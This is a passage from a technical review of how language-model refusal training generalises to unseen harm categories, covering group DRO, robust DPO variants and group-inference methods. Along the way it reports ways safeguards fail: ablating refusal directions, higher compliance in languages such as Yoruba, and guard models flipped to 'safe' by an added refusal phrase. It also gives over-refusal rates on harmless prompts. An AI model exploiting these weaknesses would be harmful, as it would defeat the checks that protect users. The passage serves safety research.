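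Gemma's health results come closest to those for an unseen category, because the model refused so few health prompts before editing. After each of the five category edits, it refused between 50% and 70% of them. The edit for health itself reached only 50%, so even direct training on the category left many prompts unrefused. The health test seems to have only ten prompts, and each edit was run once, so the differences between edits could easily be chance. Kasliwal and colleagues think no edit worked well because the model's representation of health was too weak.

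### Recognising a harm and refusing it

A model can fail to refuse because it doesn't recognise a request as harmful, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. Results from other languages show that refusals can fail even when the mechanism behind them is present. Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages and found that refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages. Removing the English direction made models comply with harmful requests in every language. Yet even before the removal, the models complied far more often in some languages than in others.

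The table shows how often two models complied with 572 harmful prompts in each language. It also gives a silhouette score, which is higher when the activations for harmful and harmless prompts form more clearly separate clusters.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, complied | Llama-3.1-8B, separation | Gemma-2-9B, complied | Gemma-2-9B, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
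| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models fail in other languages because they separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly. Gemma's results fit this explanation, since its separation score was lowest in Yoruba. But Llama separated the prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet complied over 20 times as often in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same mismatch between separation and compliance.

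One possible reason is that the silhouette score reflects distance in every dimension, while refusal may depend mainly on how far a prompt lies along the refusal direction. Harmful prompts in Yoruba could form a distinct cluster without lying far enough along that direction to be refused. The harmful prompts that models answered did tend to lie between the refused ones and the harmless ones. The researchers calculated the refusal directions from prompts that the model was already inclined to refuse, which makes it less surprising that the directions are nearly parallel.

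Reblitz-Richardson studied whether refusal uses what a model knows about right and wrong. The main experiments used OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes copies saved throughout training. The directions that distinguish moral from neutral content formed early in pretraining and were stable by the end. The refusal direction was largely new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its closest equivalent in the pretrained model.

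Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the activations between matched requests to see which parts changed the model's moral judgements and which changed its refusals. Swapping more of the moral information changed the judgements further, but the effect on refusals levelled off at what a single harm direction could achieve. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and to leave out much of the information the model could use to judge a request. If so, the model might classify helping a manager guess who wants to join a union as wrong, but still help the manager.

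The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one model and 42 matched pairs of requests, and a similar check on Llama-3.1-8B suggested that its refusals do respond to broader moral content. But other work also separates recognizing harm from refusing. Zhao and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. When Park and colleagues added the remainder for hate, harassment and violence, Qwen became 61 percentage points more likely to call a harmless prompt harmful, but it refused only 1% of the prompts.

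### Which unseen harms are most at risk

If refusals carry over mainly through a general signal of harm, they are most likely to fail in unseen categories that the model doesn't recognise as harmful. These probably include copyright infringement, worker surveillance, and harms that people began to commit or object to only after pretraining.

Models should refuse an unfamiliar request more reliably when it involves obvious violence or theft than when the harm is harder to recognize. The weak results for health in Kasliwal and colleagues' study fit this pattern, as do Kumar and colleagues' results for political campaigning and unqualified advice, although developers may also have trained the models to answer some of these requests.

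A developer can easily test whether a model recognizes harmful requests by asking it whether each one could cause harm, and asking the same about matched harmless requests. If the model can't tell them apart, there is little reason to expect it to refuse the right ones. Even a model that can tell them apart may not refuse the harmful ones. The test also requires someone to have thought of the harm, so it can't by itself identify harms missing from a list.

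The larger problem with this inference is that known harms may share a structure that a new harm lacks. Park and colleagues kept only pairs of prompts in which the model refused the harmful one and answered the harmless one. This suits a study of how refusals work, but it excludes the harms a model fails to recognise, which are the ones that matter here. Most of the other studies took their prompts from well-known public benchmarks, and developers have had good reason to train against the harms in those.

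Refusal training may also create some of the shared structure. Orgad and colleagues measured how much they could reduce harmful answers for a given small loss of general knowledge. They achieved a 92% reduction in the released version of Llama-3.1-8B but only 48% in the pretrained one. In OLMo-3-7B, with refusals disabled and a somewhat larger loss allowed, the reduction was 39% after supervised fine-tuning and 94% after DPO. These figures measure how separate harmful answers are from ordinary abilities, not how much different harms have in common. Orgad and colleagues also say they can't fully separate the effect of safety training from that of further training in general. Still, if safety training brings the harms it covers under one mechanism, that mechanism may not cover a harm left out of training.

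A better test would start from a pretrained model and leave one category of harm out of its refusal training. The researcher would calculate a general harm direction from the other categories, then measure whether harmful prompts from the held-out category lie further along it than matched harmless ones, and whether the model refuses the harmful prompts. If they lie no further along it, the general signal doesn't cover that harm. If they lie much further along it but the model still answers, refusal must depend on something else, such as a signal specific to the category. None of the studies described here left a category out of refusal training in this way.

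## Training for the worst category

Ordinary refusal training minimises the average loss, so a rare harm category has little influence on the model. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) concentrates on whichever category currently has the highest loss. This may well improve refusals in rare categories, but it guarantees nothing about a category with no training examples. No published study appears to have applied group DRO to harm categories and then tested a withheld one.

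### The average loss and the highest loss

Suppose there are *n* training examples, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, and ℓ(*θ*; *z*) is the loss on example *z* of a model with parameters *θ*. ERM chooses the parameters that minimise the average:

(1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(*θ*; *z*ᵢ).

DRO starts from an uncertainty set *U*, which contains the distributions of requests that the model might face after release. It chooses the parameters that minimise the highest expected loss over the set:

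max over *Q* in *U* of E[ℓ(*θ*; *z*)], with *z* drawn from *Q*.

In group DRO, *U* contains every mixture of some labelled groups of training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the version that most later work builds on. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If *L*ₖ(*θ*) is the average loss in group *k*, the objective therefore simplifies to

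max over *k* of *L*ₖ(*θ*).

In the earlier example, 20 of the 10,000 refusal examples concern exam cheating, so they account for 0.2% of the ERM objective. Under group DRO, they determine the whole objective whenever exam cheating has the highest loss of any category.

A developer who uses group DRO for refusals should include groups of harmless requests, because if every group consisted of harmful requests, the model could lower the highest loss by refusing everything. Sagawa and colleagues define each group by the correct answer and a misleading feature. In their Waterbirds dataset of edited photographs, the answer is "waterbird" or "landbird" and the misleading feature is a background of water or land, which makes four groups. The equivalent for malware would be one group of harmful requests for malware and another of harmless questions about computer security.

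### How the group weights change

The algorithm alternates between changing the weights of the groups and training the model:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Measure the model's loss on a sample from each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by *e* to the power of *η* times its loss, where *η* is a step size.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Take a gradient step that lowers the weighted loss, then return to step 2.

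Sagawa and colleagues use random samples instead of measuring every group's loss on the full dataset. Their method's running time differs from ordinary training's by less than 5%.

Suppose three harm categories have losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with equal weights and a step size of 1. Step 3 multiplies their weights by about 1.11, 1.35 and 1.82. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.43. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the third category would have about 95% of the weight. In practice its loss should fall as the model trains on it, and another category may then come to have the largest weight.

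No mixture of these three categories has a loss above 0.6. An unseen category isn't in any of the mixtures, so its loss could be higher, such as 0.9. The algorithm can't give it a weight either, because it has no examples on which to measure the category's loss or take a gradient step.

Group DRO can't distinguish a category that is hard to learn from one with bad labels. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the "other" group had the highest harmful response rate, but many of its prompts weren't clearly harmful. Group DRO might have put most of its weight on that group, leaving less for malware or fraud.

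### Why large networks also need regularisation

A large network can memorise its training data. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves group DRO nothing to correct. The network may still do badly on new examples from a small group, because it memorised the few it saw without learning what they have in common.

Sagawa and colleagues found this on Waterbirds and two other datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare in the data. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and words such as "never" misleadingly suggest a contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

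| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4,795 | 162,770 | 206,175 |
| Examples in the smallest group | 56 | 1,387 | 1,521 |
| ERM, full training | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, full training | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With full training, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, and group DRO gave a clear improvement only on Waterbirds. Stopping early is a form of regularisation, which means limiting how closely a model can fit its training data. A model that can't fit all its training data makes some errors, and under ERM these fall mostly in the small groups, where they have little effect on the average. Group DRO avoids this, and its average accuracy was at most three points lower. A strong penalty on large parameters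 worked about as well as early stopping on the two image datasets but didn't help on MultiNLI.

Small groups still have a larger gap between training and test performance. Sagawa and colleagues allow for this by adding *C*/√*n*ₖ to each group's loss, where *n*ₖ is the group's size and *C* is a constant that the developer tunes. If *C* is 1, the loss rises by 0.1 for a group of 100 examples and by 0.01 for a group of 10,000. On Waterbirds, with a strong parameter penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

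Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with a seemingly simpler method, which gives small groups more weight from the start by sampling every group equally often. With both methods tuned, equal sampling came close to group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%). On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, against 77.7% for group DRO and 66.4% for ERM, apparently because the model fitted the rarest group at the expense of the others. A group's size is a poor predictor of its difficulty, as it was for refusals in Kumar and colleagues' results. For neural networks, there may be no fixed set of weights that gives the group DRO solution.

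Zhang and colleagues found that models learn a fixed refusal very quickly, so refusal data with stock answers may make memorisation worse. The loss on refusals would then be close to zero in every category, leaving little difference between categories for group DRO to act on. Developers who want to use group DRO for refusals should probably write varied answers, stop training early, or both.

### What other uncertainty sets can reach

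Besides mixtures of groups, the uncertainty set can be a ball around the training distribution, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance of it. How distance is measured determines whether those distributions can include new prompts.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution *Q* from the training distribution *P* is

Σ *Q*(*z*) log(*Q*(*z*)/*P*(*z*)),

where the sum runs over all possible examples. It is infinite if *Q* gives any probability to an example that *P* doesn't contain. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that a KL ball around a finite dataset can therefore only reweight the examples already in it. The worst distribution in the ball gives each example a weight proportional to *e* to the power of its loss divided by *τ*, a constant that sets how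 extreme the reweighting is. For three examples with losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and a *τ* of 1, the weights are again 0.26, 0.32 and 0.43. With a *τ* of 0.1, the third example gets about 95% of the weight. A malware prompt that isn't in the data gets no weight at any value of *τ*.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the examples in one distribution must move to turn it into another. In its simplest form, it is the average distance moved, so a ball of radius 0.1 allows every prompt to move by 0.1, or 1% of them to move by 10. The ball can include distributions with prompts that aren't in the training data, but prompts that are far away can have only a small share of the probability.

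What counts as "far away" depends on the distance measure the developer chooses, which is usually based on a model's internal representation of the text. Moved examples normally keep their labels, so this training teaches the model to refuse requests close to known harmful ones and answer requests close to known harmless ones. It helps with an unseen harm only if the harm is closer, by that measure, to known harms than to harmless requests. A request for malware may well be closer to a question about antivirus software than to a request for a fake bank email, and enlarging the ball could then make the model more willing to help with malware.

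In 2021, Krueger and colleagues extended group DRO in another way, by allowing negative group weights as long as the weights still sum to 1. In the earlier example, weights of −0.6, 0 and 1.6 give a loss of 0.9, the same as for the unseen category. But this loss is still calculated only from the three known categories, so training to reduce it would help with the unseen category only if that category differed from the worst known one in the same way that the worst differs from the easiest.

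Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very broad set of distributions can include implausible ones and make the model too pessimistic. In refusal training, such a model would probably refuse many harmless requests.

### KL and Wasserstein versions of DPO

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of ball into DPO. Their KL version computes the DPO loss for each preference pair, reweights the pairs as described above and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. When *τ* is 0.005, the lowest value they used, a pair gets more than seven times the weight of a pair whose loss is 0.01 lower.

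The Wasserstein version uses an approximation. Moving an example a short distance *ρ* in the worst direction raises its loss by about *ρ* times the size of the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes as the example moves. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the DPO loss:

*ρ* × √(average squared size of the gradient).

The approximation holds when the ball's radius, *ρ*, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. With 100 times as much data, the radius is a tenth as large. The theory behind the penalty therefore covers small changes to known prompts better than it covers an unfamiliar harm.

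In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then tested it as the preferences shifted towards anger. DPO got much worse as the shift grew, while both robust versions were stable. In another, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of objectives such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five test objectives, three of which were not used in training. In these experiments, the preferred answer could change while the prompts stayed the same, whereas with an unseen harm the prompt is unfamiliar but the developer still wants a refusal.

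The third experiment used general ability tests. These are some of the results:

| Model and training | Following instructions | Maths | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, DPO | 55% | 8% | 36% |
| Llama 3B, KL version | 74% | 19% | 35% |
| Llama 3B, Wasserstein version | 62% | 6% | 36% |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 62% | 3% | 44% |
| Llama 8B, KL version (*τ* = 0.01) | 75% | 22% | 36% |

The KL version's advantage may come partly from a weak baseline, since DPO oddly left the 8B model worse at maths than the 3B one. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, also trained Llama 8B with ordinary DPO, using the same reward model to choose the preferred answers. Their model scored 75.4% on following instructions and 19.5% on maths, close to Xu and colleagues' KL version. The comparison is inexact because the training data and schedules differed, but it suggests that ordinary DPO, done carefully,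 might have achieved most of the gain.

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal and Sasnauskas (2025) study a more relevant shift, a change in the prompts themselves. They trained robust versions of RLHF and DPO on one preference dataset and tested them on two others. The robust reward models were more accurate on average, with marked gains on some tasks, such as reasoning. But a new dataset differs from the old one in many ways, and improvement on reasoning is weak evidence of how well a model will refuse requests involving an unfamiliar kind of harm.

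Robust training may also need more data. Under simplifying assumptions about the model, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the parameters shrinks at least as fast as *n* to the power −1/4 for their robust versions of DPO, where *n* is the number of training examples, compared with −1/2 for ordinary DPO. At exactly those rates, halving the error would take 16 times as much data with the robust versions and four times as much with ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether the true rate for the robust versions is better.

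### Groups in preference training

In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues applied group DRO to preference learning in a method called group robust preference optimisation (GRPO). It computes a separate DPO loss for each group's preferences and trains against the worst-case weighting of those losses. They designed it for groups of people with different preferences, but a developer could use the same objective with harm categories as the groups. The abbreviation GRPO more often refers to group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm whose "groups" are sets of answers to the same prompt, so a developer who reports using GRPO has not necessarily trained for the worst category.

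Even when a category is in the training data, its examples may not represent it well. For example, all 20 prompts about exam cheating might concern school maths exams, while users ask about driving tests. Jo and colleagues therefore let each group's distribution shift within a Wasserstein ball, in addition to letting the proportions of the groups change. The radius of a group's ball is proportional to 1/√*n*ₖ, so the ball for a group of 100 examples is ten times as wide as the ball for a group of 10,000. Jo and colleagues measure distance in the network's second-to-last layer and never allow a label to change.

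Jo and colleagues report that existing robust methods failed when the small groups in standard benchmarks changed between training and testing, even when the change came only from splitting the data differently. Their own method held up much better. For rare harms, a high worst-category score may therefore depend on test prompts that resemble the few training examples. But the set of distributions their method guards against contains no new groups, so it covers an unseen category only if that category lies within the small ball around a known one.

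Jian and Yang's tri-level method protects against three kinds of shift in DPO:

- For shifts in the proportions of groups, it raises the weights of groups with high losses.
- For shifts in the prompts within a group, it changes each prompt's internal representation slightly, in whatever direction raises the loss, and trains on the result.
- For errors in the preferences, it assumes that a small share of the labels might be the wrong way round.

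The third part stops the model from becoming too confident. The standard DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers widens. If the loss allows for 5% of the labels being wrong, it is lowest at a margin of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and rises beyond that.

Jian and Yang tested the method on a dataset of emotional text, which they divided into six groups with a clustering algorithm. They changed the proportions of the groups and measured how often the model ranked the preferred answer higher in its worst group. For a small Qwen model, this accuracy was 76.2% with DPO, 76.8% with group weights alone, 80.4% with changes to the prompts alone and 81.7% with all three parts. Using group weights alone is equivalent to group robust preference optimisation. Across two models and five test settings, this version's worst-group accuracy was always within 1.3 points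 of DPO's.

This result is discouraging for group weights, although the clusters may not have matched the model's real weaknesses, and both models were small (0.5 and one billion parameters). Changing the prompts helped more, even though the test was a shift in group proportions. That is mildly encouraging for unseen harms, because prompt changes don't depend on category labels. But all six groups were in the training data, and the researchers tested preferences about emotional text rather than refusals.

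### One requirement for each prompt

The closest experiment on refusals treats each prompt separately, much as if every prompt were its own group. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, started from a helpful but unsafe version of Llama-7B and trained it to change as little as possible while meeting two requirements:

- For every unsafe training prompt, the probability of a refusal must be above a threshold.
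- For every safe training prompt, it must be below another threshold.

Each prompt has its own multiplier, which sets how strongly training enforces its requirement. Suppose the threshold for unsafe prompts is 0.9 and the model refuses one of them with probability 0.7. That prompt's multiplier rises in proportion to the shortfall of 0.2, and it starts to fall once the probability passes 0.9. Unlike group DRO, this method stops enforcing the requirement on a prompt that already meets it. A developer can also loosen the requirement for individual prompts, subject to a penalty, so that one mislabelled example doesn't distort the whole model.

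The resulting model refused 100% of held-out unsafe prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Constraining only the average over the training prompts, or using the baseline methods, lowered the win rate by 9% at the same refusal rate. On a second safety dataset, a classifier judged 96% of the model's answers harmless. Constraining the average gave less reliable results there, and the stricter of two versions reached 78%, plus or minus 30 points. In a related experiment on ranking search results, making the average constraint stricter mostly improved examples that were already easy and did little for the hardest ones.

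The held-out prompts came from BeaverTails, which also supplied the unsafe training prompts, so they probably cover the same harms. The win rate was measured on ordinary instructions, so it doesn't show whether the model refuses harmless questions on dangerous subjects. The experiment shows that focusing training on the worst cases can improve refusals within a dataset with a modest drawback, which is useful for rare categories, but it doesn't show whether refusals also improve outside the dataset.

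Other work withholds harm categories but doesn't use group DRO. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports how often narrowly fine-tuned models gave harmful answers, including in HarmBench categories left out of the fine-tuning. For example, it tests models fine-tuned on harassment with requests about chemical and biological harm. It excludes copyright because even the fully safety-trained models did badly on it. A study that combined such a test with Hounie and colleagues' method, or group DRO itself, would show directly whether training for the worst known category helps with an unknown one.

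### Two recent safety papers with groups

Two papers from August 2026 organise safety data into groups, but neither trains for the worst harm category.

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, do train with groups. Each group contains several versions of one request, such as a role-play or a translation. They apply the same seven kinds of rewording to 250 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, so the model can't learn to refuse a request because of its form. One of their two methods, A-GCRT, penalises differences in the model's tendency to refuse versions of the same request. A second penalty pushes the group's average towards refusal if the request is harmful and towards an answer if it isn't.

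The other method, WIFA-Boost, trains in two stages and puts more emphasis on safety. These are the results for models trained with harmful requests from AdvBench:

| Model and training | Refuses reworded harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench) | Refuses harmless prompts (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WIFA-Boost | 63.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, A-GCRT | 46.7% | 17.4% |
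| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 30.5% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WIFA-Boost | 46.8% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, A-GCRT | 42.2% | 38.9% |

A-GCRT made Qwen refuse more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones, although refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest rose from 10.7% to 16.3%. Across three models, the average success rate of 15 kinds of attack that weren't in training fell from 47.2% to 12.4% with A-GCRT and to 9.7% with WIFA-Boost. These are good results for familiar harms in new wording. Some of the gain may come from unfamiliar harms, because SORRY-Bench has many more harm categories than 250 requests are likely to cover well, but we can't tell because the results pool all the categories.

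The other paper, *When Refusal Looks Safe*, compares groups of training examples and evaluates existing guard models but doesn't train by groups. It concerns the gap in guard training data described earlier, where almost no harmful answers contain a refusal. The researchers measured how often adding a refusal phrase to a harmful answer made a guard model wrongly change its verdict from harmful to safe. For WildGuard-7B, this happened with 37.7% of harmful answers, compared with 0.7% when the added sentence was unrelated. The rate was 5% to 6% for two guard models based on Aegis2, a dataset with more varied safe answers. Suppressing a few internal components, without retraining, cut the average rate for seven guard models from 16.4% to 3.4%.

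Group DRO could help with only one of the two training sets behind these failures. One could sort answers to harmful prompts into four groups, by whether they are harmful and whether they contain a refusal. GR-Train has 114 harmful answers with a refusal among its 43,074 answers to harmful prompts, and group DRO could give those 114 much more weight. WildGuardMix has none among 21,286, so someone would have to write some examples before there was a loss to measure for that group.

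### Whether hard groups build features that transfer

Group DRO could help with unseen categories even without a guarantee. A model that has to recognise waterbirds on land can't rely on the background, so it has to learn what the birds look like. It should then do better with a waterbird on a background it has never seen, such as a car park. Similarly, a model trained to refuse politely worded fraud may have to rely on the purpose of a request rather than on alarming words, which could help it refuse requests for unfamiliar kinds of harm.

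Sagawa and colleagues give this idea a little support. Their additional experiments suggest group DRO can keep worst-group accuracy high even when the groups are imperfectly specified, so it may not need exactly the right categories. They leave shifts beyond the specified groups to future work. Xu and colleagues' gains on the three objectives that weren't in training also fit the idea, but those gains came from KL and Wasserstein balls, and regularisation alone might explain them.

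Some evidence also suggests that ordinary training (ERM) already learns the useful features. Jo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Izmailov and colleagues, which found that ERM can produce robust features if one then reweights the data selectively. If so, group DRO may mainly change how the model uses its features rather than build new ones. The model would learn to use them for the groups in its training data, but might not do so for other groups. The small effect of group weights in Jian and Yang's experiment is consistent with this but does not prove it.

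For language models, the benefit depends largely on whether giving the hard category extra weight in training strengthens the general signal of harm or only a signal specific to that category. A method that favours training on what different groups have in common seems more promising than one that always focuses on the worst group. Piratla and colleagues proposed a method like this for classifiers in 2022, but whether it would work for refusals is unknown.

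Group DRO may need surprisingly few examples of a previously unseen category to protect performance on it. The smallest group in Waterbirds had only 56 training images, yet tuned group DRO was at least 91% accurate in every group. Refusals may need more examples than bird photographs do. But once someone has thought of a new harm, writing a hundred varied requests for it, along with matched harmless ones, will probably help more than any uncertainty set built without them.

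## Inferring harm categories without labels

Group DRO needs to know which group each training example belongs to, and many refusal datasets don't record harm categories. Group inference, which uses an algorithm to divide the data into groups, can help recover known categories whose labels are missing and split a broad category such as fraud into narrower ones. It can't discover a category that has no examples in the data, so developers who want to find new kinds of misuse have to look elsewhere, mainly at how people use the model after release.

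### Training again on the failures

Perhaps the simplest method comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. Their method, JTT, works like this:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Build a new training set that contains each of those examples several times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on the new set.

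Stopping the first model's training early matters because a network that has memorised its training data would make no errors to list. For refusals, the errors would be harmful prompts that the first model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 harmful prompts concern exam cheating. The first model fails to refuse 50 of the 1,000, and 30 of those failures are about exam cheating. If the new training set repeats every failure 20 times, it contains:

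- 30 × 20 + 30 = 630 prompts about exam cheating
- 20 × 20 + 920 = 1,320 prompts about everything else.

Exam cheating therefore rises from 6% of the training weight to 630 out of 1,950, or about 32%. If ten of the 50 failures had been about exam cheating, its share would have risen to 13%. Ten mislabelled prompts among the failures would rise from 1% of the weight to about 10%, so JTT, like group DRO, is vulnerable to bad labels. A category with no training prompts still gets no weight.

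The list of failures doesn't have to be very accurate. Liu and colleagues tested JTT on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of some groups of people are a misleading sign of toxicity. The group on which ordinary training did worst made up about 1% of each training set and 2% to 19% of the failures, so most of the repeated examples came from other groups. Even so, JTT closed 75% of the average gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% with ordinary training, 86.7% with JTT and 91.4% with group DRO.

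Liu and colleagues also replaced every failure on the Waterbirds list with a random example from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to work mainly by changing the mix of groups, so it may help with a rare category that the first model often gets wrong. It will do little for a rare category whose training prompts the first model already refuses, even if that model would fail on new prompts in that category.

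### Splitting the data where a shortcut fails

Some methods look for environments, which are parts of the data that differ in how reliable a clue is. For example, alarming words might be a good sign of harm in one dataset and a poor one in another. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is then designed to learn only from clues that are equally reliable in every environment. It requires each example to be labelled with its environment.

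Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a way to infer the environments, called EIIL:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 rather than environment 2.
3. Adjust these probabilities until the reference model's output means something as different as possible in the two environments.
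4. Train a new model on the inferred environments, using IRM or group DRO.

If *Φ*(*x*) is what the reference model extracts from example *x*, and *y* is the correct label, invariance requires that

E[*y* | *Φ*(*x*) = *h*, environment 1] = E[*y* | *Φ*(*x*) = *h*, environment 2]

for every value *h*. Step 3 looks for the split that violates this most.

Suppose the reference model refuses any prompt that contains an alarming word. The most extreme split puts the prompts this rule classifies correctly in one environment and the prompts it misclassifies in the other. The second environment would include politely worded requests for fraud and harmless questions about how to kill a computer process. Alarming words always indicate harm in the first environment but never in the second, so the new model has to rely on something else.

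Creager and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The model had to classify each digit by its shape, but colour predicted the label better than shape did in training and was mostly wrong in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so no model could be expected to score above 75%. Ordinary training scored 13.8% on the test, IRM with the true environments 65.5%, and EIIL 68.4%.

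EIIL works only if the reference model has learned the shortcut. When Creager and colleagues cut the share of wrong labels to below 10%, shape predicted the training labels better than the shortcut did. The ordinary model learned shape and did well, while EIIL treated shape as the shortcut and failed.

Even when EIIL succeeds, it groups requests by why the reference model fails on them, not by harm category. Politely worded requests for fraud and for malware would therefore end up in the same environment. This grouping may help with familiar harms in new wording, but a developer can't use it to identify which harms are rare.

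### Clustering within a broad category

Clustering is a more natural way to split a category such as fraud. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, developed a method called GEORGE for classifiers whose labels are too broad:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the broad labels.
2. Take its activations for each example from the second-to-last layer, and compress them into fewer dimensions.
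3. Divide the examples within each broad class into clusters.
4. Train a new classifier with group DRO, treating each cluster as a group.

The method relies on the fact that a classifier can't treat two groups differently if their activations have the same distribution. If a model refuses 98% of requests about bank fraud and 60% of requests about exam cheating, its activations for the two must differ. The larger the gap in refusal rates, the easier the two sets of activations should be to separate.

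Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these were often the rare groups on which the classifier did badly. They therefore divided the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and filtered out the spurious ones.

On four image tasks, GEORGE reduced the error rate in the worst subclass by an average of 22%, compared with 51% for group DRO with the true subclass labels. Accuracy in the worst cluster was also a better estimate of worst-subclass accuracy than overall accuracy was, off by less than half as much on average. For example, if a classifier is 95% accurate overall and 65% accurate in its worst subclass, accuracy in the worst cluster would typically be below 80%, low enough to reveal a problem.

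Refusal data may be harder to cluster by harm. Fomin's classifier nearly always identified the dataset a prompt came from, so clusters of prompts might correspond to datasets, languages or writing styles. Someone would have to read a sample from each cluster before calling that cluster a harm category.

### The group labels these methods still use

JTT trains without group labels but needs some to choose its settings, such as when to stop training the first model. Liu and colleagues chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate labelled validation set. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, which is lower than ordinary training achieved with well-chosen settings.

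The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled examples worked as well as the full set, although using half as many lowered worst-group accuracy to 76%. For refusals, a developer might therefore need to label only a few hundred prompts rather than the whole training set, but would still have to know which categories to label.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) uses validation labels more heavily. It begins with a short period of ordinary training and averages the activations for each class. It then scores each example by how much closer its activations are to its own class's average than to the other class's. The lower-scoring half becomes one environment and the rest the other, and training penalises differences in performance between them. Finally, the method refits the last layer of several saved versions of the model on group-labelled validation data, weighting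 every group equally, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on that data.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for ProME and some of the methods that Wang and colleagues compare it with. XRM also infers groups. DFR instead refits the last layer of an ordinary model on group-labelled data.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
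| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| EIIL | Choosing settings | 78.7% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| JTT | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| DFR | Refitting and choosing settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| ProME | Refitting and choosing settings | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Group DRO | All training data and choosing settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

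Most of these figures come from separate papers with different procedures, so small differences mean little. ProME clearly did best on CivilComments, but its inferred environments may not be the reason. In a controlled comparison on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 69% to 81% across four variants of its first stage. After refitting, all four scored between 90% and 92%, including one trained with no penalty for differences between the environments. A shorter experiment on CivilComments showed the same pattern.

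ProME's split is also a coarse way to find rare categories. Even if all 60 prompts about exam cheating fell in the lower half of the 1,000, they would make up only 12% of that half.

The XRM result is the best evidence that group inference can work without any group labels, since it roughly matched group DRO. But all three benchmark datasets have a strong misleading clue, such as the background in Waterbirds, and a method can find the groups by looking for examples where that clue fails. Exam cheating may be rare in refusal data without going against any such clue, so a method of this kind might miss it.

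### Different divisions that fit the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no method can learn from data without environment labels which clues are stable, unless it also uses added assumptions or outside information.

Their proof includes a two-environment example that is easy to adapt to refusals. Suppose a developer merges 5,000 prompts from each of two sources, and half of all the prompts are harmful. A model can judge harm from two imperfect clues, the apparent purpose of a request and its wording. The table shows two ways the sources might differ.

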